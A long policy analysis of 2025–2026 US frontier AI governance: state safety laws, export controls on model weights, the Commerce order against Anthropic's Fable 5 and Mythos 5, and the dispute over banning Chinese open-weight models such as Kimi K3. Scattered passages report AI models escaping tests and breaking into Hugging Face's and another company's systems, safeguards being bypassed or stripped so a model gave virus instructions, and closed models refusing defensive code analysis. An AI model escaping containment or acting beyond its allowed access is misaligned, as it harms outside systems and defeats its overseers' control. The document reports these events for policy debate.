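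The university consortium's treatment depends on who legally trained the model. A large private university can take in several billion dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and the revenue test counts that money even if it has nothing to do with AI. If such a university were the developer, California would treat it as a large frontier developer, with the full duties and penalties, even if the project earned nothing. If the developer were instead a separate body that no member controls, it might have almost no revenue and be in the same position as the nonprofit.

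A state university could also argue that, as part of the government, it is not a "person" under the New York and Illinois laws. Both define the term through a list of private bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". SB 53 does not define the word. None of the three laws makes the owner of a public computer responsible merely for providing it.

New York's exemption would cover a consortium of the state's universities if its work is academic research. A university in another state that offers the same model to New Yorkers gets no exemption, and neither does an independent nonprofit such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. Academic opposition to the bill continued despite the exemption. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reports that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000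 on advertisements against it.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should select developers by features of the organisation, such as how much it spends on AI research and development, and regulate the whole organisation. They say training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, as developers gain more from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Rules for individual models also miss some dangers that aren't tied to any one released model, such as a company using an unreleased system to automate its own research or letting a rival steal its methods. Banking regulators likewise examine a bank's controls as well as its individual loans. An organisation-level trigger also spares small firms and is harder to avoid by redesigning a model to stay just below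 a threshold.

The three state laws combine both approaches. They apply to a developer based on the compute used for one model, and the developer's revenue determines how extensive its obligations are. Many of those obligations concern the organisation, such as its security practices and the risks of internal use.

Revenue shows whether a developer can afford lawyers and fines, but it is a poor measure of what the developer can build. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Because investors' money is not revenue, a company like this could train a model using well over 10^26 FLOP and still face only the light duties. A university hospital's income counts towards the revenue test even though it funds no AI research. A better test would be annual spending on AI development,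 with donated compute valued at market prices as in SB 1047. This would cover the start-up and a nonprofit given large amounts of compute, but not a university with a large hospital and a small AI laboratory.

The case for regulating organisations is weaker for open-weight publishers. Supervising a closed developer covers the people who run the model, but after an open release, the people running it may have no connection to the publisher. Organisation-level rules would still govern the decision to release, so they would need to specify what tests a model must pass first. The state laws let the developer decide this.

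In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions. Its recommendations must aim the large-developer category at "well-resourced" developers, which would permit a spending test, but only the legislature can adopt one.

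### How much compute universities and nonprofits have

The best-known academic and nonprofit models of 2025 were far too small for any of this to matter. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained the largest Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion. The 6ND formula gives:

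OLMo 2 32B: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Apertus 70B: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The American threshold is nearly ninety times the first figure and sixteen times the second. Apertus reaches a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Public machines could in principle do much more. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer used for Apertus, has more than 10,000 processors, each about as fast as an H100. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would need about nine months to perform 10^26 FLOP. JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 of the same kind and would need about four months. But both machines serve many scientific fields, and giving one project all of either machine for that long would be both a political and a scientific decision.

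Money is a similar constraint in the United States. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over several years to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. At $2 per processor-hour, a single training run at the threshold would use nearly all of that money. SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but so far it requires only a plan by 1 January 2027, and only if the legislature provides funds. New York's Empire AI, which pools computing for the state's research institutions, is already exempt.

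The academic exemption therefore reduces safety little at present, and the revenue test matters more for rich start-ups than for universities. The compute threshold excludes far more than either. Training DeepSeek-V3 took only about one-thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Any academic laboratory that could match that efficiency could publish a strong model without coming under any of these laws. If training becomes cheaper, more laboratories will be able to do so, and the exemptions will remain largely irrelevant.

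### Federal law and preemption

Congress can preempt state AI laws by statute. The Senate rejected one attempt in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes several means of challenging state laws under the order, including one through the Federal Trade Commission. The order also directed the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state laws in court. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, so these efforts depend on existing federal law, the courts or Congress.

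Congress had not passed a comparable law when Illinois enacted its own in July 2026. Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to do so, the Daily Herald reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, since frontier developers will operate in all three. As of December 2026, California's law is in force, and the other two are due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

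New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState suggests that this limit could help the law survive a claim that it unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. California's law has no such limit, though it does not apply where federal law preempts it. New York, California and Illinois all allow a developer to meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved, but Illinois will approve only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

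A federal statute could extend coverage or shrink it. ARI's blueprint would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, because its test is $100 million in spending. A law that preempted state laws without setting duties of its own would leave even the large company in the example above with no frontier-specific obligations in the United States.

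## United States export controls on model weights, 2025 to 2026

Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but in June 2026 the federal government forced a developer to withdraw two models within hours. It used export control law, which is older and is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign rivals. Violations can bring criminal penalties, and officials can impose a new restriction on a single company by letter. However, the law exempts anything already public, including published weights.

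### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. According to the magazine Reason, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user. BIS lists sensitive items under Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). It can also require a licence for an unlisted item if, for example, a foreign military intelligence service might use it.

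If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Under this rule, a laboratory in San Francisco that gives controlled weights to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India, even if the weights never leave the United States. The rule does not cover releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

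Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published information and software. Information or software is published once the public can obtain it, for instance from a library or an open website, and pass it on without restriction. Nobody then needs a licence under these regulations to send it anywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information. The exclusion lets a physicist post a paper without asking the Commerce Department, and it applies equally to weights that a developer has posted on Hugging Face.

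### The Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time, as ECCN 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A related provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology.

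The rule did not control open-weight models. BIS reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Excluding open models made little practical difference in 2025, since even Llama 3.1 405B had been trained with less than 40 per cent of the threshold compute. But the regulations don't cover published weights, however large the model. A company with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP would generally have needed permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, but could have posted them publicly without it.

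Exempting published weights is more reasonable than it sounds if the aim was to stop leading companies from moving their best weights to poorly secured data centres abroad. Those companies had strong commercial reasons to keep their weights private, so BIS could expect few of them to escape the rule by publishing, but the rule could not stop a company that wanted to publish.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove ECCN 4E091 until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although many accounts call the 2025 announcement a rescission. A control on closed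 weights was therefore still in the regulations, but unenforced, when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

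Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement applies immediately, whereas an agency normally has to publish a new rule and often has to invite comments first. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. An address in Ohio does not show that a user is a citizen, and giving a foreigner there access can be a deemed export. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

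The letter gave no detailed reason, and the two sides disagree about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its faults, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified, because there is no published test for when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute with clear standards.

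The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the other requirements. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with added safeguards, while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later that month. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations says the government later removed the controls, but gives no date. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

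### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The order depends on treating access to a model as an export of it. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of ordinary software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), businesses still rely on these opinions, which remain on the BIS website.

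The deemed-export part of the order has a similar problem. It requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. A foreign employee who works directly with the weights is in a different position. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself, but a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users.

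Commerce might reply that a rival can acquire a model's abilities through distillation, without obtaining its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. That is a good answer for foreign users inside the United States, but it does not settle the matter for users abroad, because sending controlled object code out of the country is an export. The advisory opinions on remote use are the stronger argument for users abroad.

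Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon could qualify, and a user who reads them has clearly received them. But this theory covers only particular answers, and Lutnick's letter named the models. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were so weak that only a complete ban would stop the dangerous answers.

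The letter's two legal grounds also fit the restriction poorly. One is a power over military intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, which hardly explains a restriction on every foreigner. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It isn't limited to certain countries, but it still requires an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked it. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

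Remote use is probably not an export under the present regulations, but Anthropic complied with the order anyway. Fable had been offline for eleven days when Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. A company facing criminal penalties is unlikely to keep a service running while it waits for a judge, so even a doubtful order can make a closed model unavailable to everyone for weeks.

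### The same order against published weights

Anthropic could comply within hours because it controlled access to every authorised copy of both models. If Lutnick had instead sent his letter to OpenAI about gpt-oss-120b, ten months after OpenAI published the weights, the regulations would not have applied because the weights were already public. A takedown would also have left other people's copies in use.

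The publication exclusion helps closed developers less. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid export control, since so many people had used Fable. This seems wrong, because those people had received answers from the model but could not download it and pass it on. If wide use of a service counted as publication, whether a closed model was subject to export control would depend on its popularity.

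The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as a response to the order. Z.ai cannot have trained the model overnight, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and advertising. GLM-5.2 was not an equal replacement for Fable. US government evaluators later judged it comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Foreign users therefore lost access to a model they could not fully replace with a download, though GLM-5.2 was not far behind.

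Each open release also makes it harder to justify controls on closed models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government might apply. Under an incremental test, it would control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, while under a capability test, it would control any model with a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. Once someone publishes an equally capable model, restricting the closed one achieves little under the incremental test. Hoefer also takes the capability test seriously, because a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act only after the capability has spread. But this argument for acting early has little force once weights are public.

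### Controls before release

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious place to test this is the developer's own server, before the weights are uploaded. The exclusion does not cover weights until they are published, and a letter about the weights themselves would avoid the dispute over remote use.

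BIS would first have to know that a release was coming. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up cooperation between developers and the government before release, but participation is voluntary. It is also unclear whether uploading weights requires a licence. A developer could argue that it does not, because posting the weights publishes them, while BIS could reply that the weights were still controlled when the upload began. If the developer is right, it can end the government's authority over its model by uploading the weights.

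BIS could remove this doubt by narrowing the exclusion, which is part of its own regulations. It already controls some published encryption software unless the publisher meets certain conditions, and since 2020 it has also controlled published files that let an automated machine make a gun. A similar exception could cover the weights of models above some level of capability. The sanctions statute that the Treasury uses forbids controls on "informational materials", but according to the Harvard Law Review essay, this limit does not apply to the export regulations. Congress could make the change more securely by statute. Either way, an American company that posted covered weights without a licence would be breaking the law, and most companies would not risk it. The exclusion is therefore a policy choice, within constitutional limits. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating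 AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but wants free-speech safeguards in any licensing scheme.

BIS can normally approve one buyer and refuse another. Anyone can download open weights, however, so permission to post them is permission to export them to everyone. An article on Just Security argues that identity checks on users would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. Checks meant to exclude foreign nationals would not stop an American criminal. Refusing a licence would keep the weights from American criminals too, but only as a side effect of a law written for another purpose.

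Another Just Security article warns that stopping American open-weight development would push users towards Chinese models. This is a serious objection to a broad ban, since many universities and small firms depend on open models. The objection is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that no published model has. Refusing a licence for that model would delay the ability's spread until a foreign publisher caught up, and a few months can be enough to repair vulnerable software.

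China may soon control the release of some weights itself. In October 2026 its government proposed adding advanced AI models to its list of restricted exports, and immediately required exporters to register certain transfers in advance. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the proposed thresholds include 10^26 FLOP and two trillion parameters. The proposed controls would not cover access through a developer's online service, which is almost the reverse of the June order. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that registration applies when a company licenses its technology abroad, but that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If posting weights under an open licence counts, China will have a pre-release control that the United States lacks.

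### Chips and rented computing

The other chokepoint is the hardware needed for training. BIS already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a company could try to rent them in a third country. The rule that removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026 also requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

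The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For one chip, this is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100, at about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counts as 16,000 units, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough chips for the largest training runs, but an efficient developer could still train a strong model below the threshold. BIS adds together the computing a customer receives from linked data centres, though it may struggle to detect the links if a customer rents from several unrelated firms.

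This control has a better legal basis than the June order in one respect, because the chips are undoubtedly controlled items and BIS can attach conditions to their export. BIS's authority over the rental service itself is more doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to the regulations.

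Khawam's chokepoints thus allow some control over who can train a large model, but not over what a developer does with the finished weights. The November data-centre rule restricts customers by where they or their parent companies are based. It does not stop an American or French publisher from renting as many chips as it can afford and releasing the weights of the model it trains, and it hardly affects volunteers who train a model on processors they already own.

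Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that even the controls on Chinese companies work, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip restrictions. But the gap might have narrowed faster without them, and the rules on renting chips abroad were unsettled for most of that time. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying H200s, a more advanced Nvidia chip, after Washington approved limited sales, which is a better reason for doubt. China wanted to create demand for domestic chips, and American licences will matter less to its developers as they become able to use more of those chips.

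## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over banning foreign open-weight models

Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, but in July 2026 American officials faced Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model that anyone in America would soon be able to download. Some officials wanted to ban such models, most of the technology industry objected, and the administration dropped the idea for the time being. It then also left open-weight models out of its own safety review.

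### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, at first only through its own online service. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which builds the visible part of websites and apps. It also ranked above Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text answers and cost roughly 40 per cent less.

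A less favorable assessment by the American and British governments put K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in a discussion published by CFR, a foreign policy think tank. Blind coding tests mostly show which output people prefer, so the government assessment is a better guide to how much K3 would help an attacker.

Moonshot posted K3's weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham and Xu explain why the company would give away such an expensive product. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, while the later open ones won it users abroad. Moonshot also has too little hardware to serve everyone, and had to pause new sign-ups after the K3 launch.

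K3's licence lets a company run the model internally for free. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to the model, and almost every cloud platform earns more than that. The European Commission denies Llama 3.1 the AI Act's open-source exemption because of a similar clause that starts at 700 million users, so K3 would presumably not qualify either.

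### The accusations against Moonshot

Quartz (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot on 22 July of distilling Fable through a covert platform and acquiring banned Nvidia servers in Thailand. China's commerce ministry rejected the distillation charge and argued that companies in both countries commonly distill models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

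In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) doubts that Moonshot had time to distill Fable. Fable had returned from its suspension only fifteen days before K3's launch, which makes it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable. But a developer can train a nearly finished model on another model's answers fairly quickly, so the dates don't disprove the charge.

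Both accusations concern how Moonshot obtained its chips and training data. If true, they would justify penalties whether K3 was open or closed, but they give no reason to treat its weights as dangerous. The White House seems to have accepted this distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as condemning covert, industrial-scale distillation and, in the same statement, praising legitimate distillation for its role in open innovation.

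### What officials considered

The Trump administration had considered restrictions a year before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four measures from 2025: putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a security advisory against their models, an order making American hosts liable for security breaches, and rules under Commerce's powers over technology supply chains. Officials who worried about harming innovation stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, senior officials in July 2026 also discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese publishers of open models.

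The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, so listing Moonshot could stop it from receiving American technology but would not by itself forbid Americans to download K3. A source told Axios that a listing would effectively cut off American access. If so, it would be because companies avoid doing business with listed firms even when the law allows it.

Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding most transactions with Moonshot. As Graham and Xu point out, the company's new source of revenue makes it easier to regulate. If K3 were free for everyone, a cloud company could offer it without dealing with Moonshot. But the licence requires a contract, so sanctions would prevent large American platforms from lawfully licensing the model to sell it. Sanctions might not block the free download, because the sanctions statute exempts informational materials.

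The supply-chain powers come closest to a product ban. Commerce used them in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, though it did not penalise people who kept using existing copies. An equivalent order against K3 would also have to define what counts as K3. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, asks what would happen to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a modified version on a European server.

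### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 22 July about 180 founders and companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the administration opposing a ban. Two days later 25 larger firms, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a second letter, as The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reported. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text of the second letter and lists its signatories, who numbered more than 270 by 3 August.

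The signatories argue that open weights let small firms build products without paying frontier prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let outsiders find faults. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pursue unlawful copying of closed models through narrower laws.

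Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models days earlier. Prime Intellect, which organises decentralized training runs, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes models, also signed, but Anthropic did not.

Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. Developers of closed models have the opposite interest, and David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they are not evidence about whether a ban would work.

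Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied ever wanting to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using the models would do nothing about criminals or terrorists, because the ban would rarely apply to them. He added that it would not weaken the Chinese military, which could use a secret model. He favored restricting chips, acting against large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

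Amodei disputes that wide access favours defenders, because someone with a good enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. His objection is persuasive for biology, but the signatories have a better case in computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days. In July an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to review what The Next Web reported were more than 17,000 actions.

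### How a ban would work in practice

Hugging Face would almost certainly obey an order to remove K3. It is an American company, and Nvidia, which confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face, depends on the Commerce Department for export licences. But Moonshot could post the file on a Chinese site, and people with copies could share them directly. The file is 1.56 terabytes and takes about three and a half hours to download at a gigabit per second. Removing K3 could increase the risk of hidden backdoors, because lawful users would lose a trusted source and might download altered copies from strangers. Hugging Face would also have to decide which of the many models derived from K3 it must remove.

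A rule for cloud companies would have more effect, because K3 is too large for an ordinary computer. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need:

1,560 / 80 = 19.5, or at least 20 H100s

To leave room for the model's working memory, a user would probably rent three servers with eight processors each, which would cost about $1,150 a day at $2 per processor-hour. Most people who want to run K3 would therefore depend on a cloud company, and the large American ones would stop offering the model if the law required it.

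Cloud providers could not easily stop a customer who rented bare machines and loaded a private copy of the model, unless the law made them inspect what customers run. A criminal group could also afford a few days on a foreign cloud. Lawful users would be affected unevenly. If the rule covered only clouds, a large bank with its own data centre could keep using the model, while a small firm would have to switch to another one. The liability order considered in 2025 might have had the same effect as a ban, because few hosts would guarantee the security of a model they had not built.

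App stores matter much less. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores in January 2025 when a law against it took effect, and they would remove Moonshot's chatbot app if ordered to. Americans could still reach the service through a browser. The removal would keep some people from sending personal data to a Chinese company, but they would lose a cheap chatbot. It would not affect anyone who had the weights, because K3 runs on any suitable machine, unlike TikTok's app, which is of little use without its owner's servers.

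A ban on business use would bind firms that have investors, auditors or government contracts. PBS reported that the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model. Having disclosed this, the company would have to rebuild the product under a ban. A more secretive firm could fine-tune the model, rename it and use it internally, and investigators would struggle to identify it from its answers alone.

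A ban could do considerable harm to lawful users. In a survey cited in the start-ups' letter, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered Y Combinator's own network and apparently did not separate Chinese models from others, so it does not show how many firms a ban on Chinese models would have hurt. The Atlantic Council article recommends milder measures. Agencies can refuse to buy Chinese models for their own use, and prosecutors can pursue fraudulent accounts and theft of trade secrets.

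Schnapper-Casteras sums up this approach as regulating "conduct, not code". It deals well with the accusations against Moonshot, although Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told PBS that finding illicit distillation among ordinary requests is like looking for needles in a haystack. It offers less protection against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because prosecution may come only after the attempt.

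A ban on K3 would have made American firms less dependent on a Chinese supplier and cut Moonshot's income from them, but neither effect would have done much to stop a hostile user abroad.

### The voluntary review

After the industry's protest, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it completed a framework under which developers can submit closed models for government review before release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, under one clause, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release.

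That clause does not necessarily stop a developer from volunteering an open-weight model before posting it. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) interprets the framework as excluding such models entirely, though he notes that the public knows little about it. Either way, participation is voluntary. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for K3 because it depends on cooperation and Moonshot has little reason to cooperate.

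The exclusion is harder to justify for American developers. MacCarthy uses the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing a model's weights does not make it less likely to escape a test, and researchers reported that K3 had also escaped one, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. If Muse Spark 1.1 deserves a review, so does 1.2, and 1.2 needs it earlier because Meta cannot recall the weights once they are published.

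The White House had good reason to fear that a review would become a disguised ban, but it could have offered voluntary tests with no power to block a release. Instead, it accepted an exemption based on how developers distribute a model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, thinks the exemption could help Chinese publishers, because their models would compete in America without the scrutiny that closed American models face.

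The important federal restriction that followed was the November 2026 chip rule. Besides limiting rented computing, it requires a licence to export advanced chips to Thailand and four other countries with a high risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster. This addresses the accusation that Moonshot obtained its servers in Thailand. The rule also dropped the old export control on closed weights.

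### Removed safeguards and the value of testing

MacCarthy wants Congress to make safety reviews mandatory, include open-weight models and bar any model that fails. A common objection is that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. Users can do this, as the altered models counted by Casper and colleagues show, and MacCarthy says it sometimes takes only minutes. He cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make a dangerous virus. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct. The example therefore shows that the model no longer refused, not how much it would have helped.

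His own response to the objection is weak. He argues that closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. But a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can watch for this and close the user's account, while an open-weight publisher can't monitor fine-tuning on other people's machines or cut off access to an altered copy. Distillation produces a separate model, usually a weaker one.

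A better response is to test the model without its safeguards. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a version for biology and hacking to estimate how dangerous a hostile user could make it. If experts find that such a version gives little help with a serious attack, the result remains useful after others remove the model's refusals. People may later find better ways to draw out what the model has learned, so a reviewer should allow a wider safety margin for open weights than for a service that its developer can correct.

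As under SB 1047, a developer whose model fails could still sell access to it behind filters, but could not publish the weights without first removing the dangerous knowledge from the model. The developer might do this by leaving certain material out of the training data, and Amodei mentions promising research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies". If such methods don't work well enough, the developer cannot release the model openly.

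Critics therefore have some grounds for calling mandatory testing a ban in effect. Masnick accuses Anthropic in his headline of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, though much of his argument concerns distillation, which he considers a form of learning. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, in The American Conservative, argues more directly that mandatory testing could significantly restrict the development and spread of open models.

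This is probably correct for the most capable models, and Amodei should admit it more plainly, but it does not apply to the great majority of open models. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and academia, and a capable model that passes the test could still be released. The outcome depends on how dangerous a capability must be before a model fails. A test that failed any model able to find software bugs would deprive defenders of useful tools, while one limited to substantial help with mass-casualty weapons would affect few publishers at present.

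To enforce a bar on a model, MacCarthy would rely on the same hosts and clouds as a ban on K3 would. He argues that driving dangerous models underground makes them less attractive, as with other illegal goods. This should deter casual users, especially of models that need rented servers, but it would do much less to deter a foreign publisher. MacCarthy accepts this and would make compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States, partly to gain leverage in talks with China. That condition matters to Moonshot now that it charges cloud resellers, but it matters less to a publisher that earns nothing from American users.

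### Releasing weights in stages

A government could also regulate when developers publish weights, without permanently deciding whether they may publish them. Under a staged or tiered release, the developer first gives the model to testers, then offers it as a monitored service, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months. Moonshot ran K3 as a service for eleven days before publishing its weights.

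Those eleven days probably had more to do with marketing than with safety, but they show that a delay need not ruin an open-weight business. A rule could require a longer delay for the most capable models, giving security teams time to fix vulnerable software. Start-ups would wait somewhat longer for a free model, though they could pay for access in the meantime.

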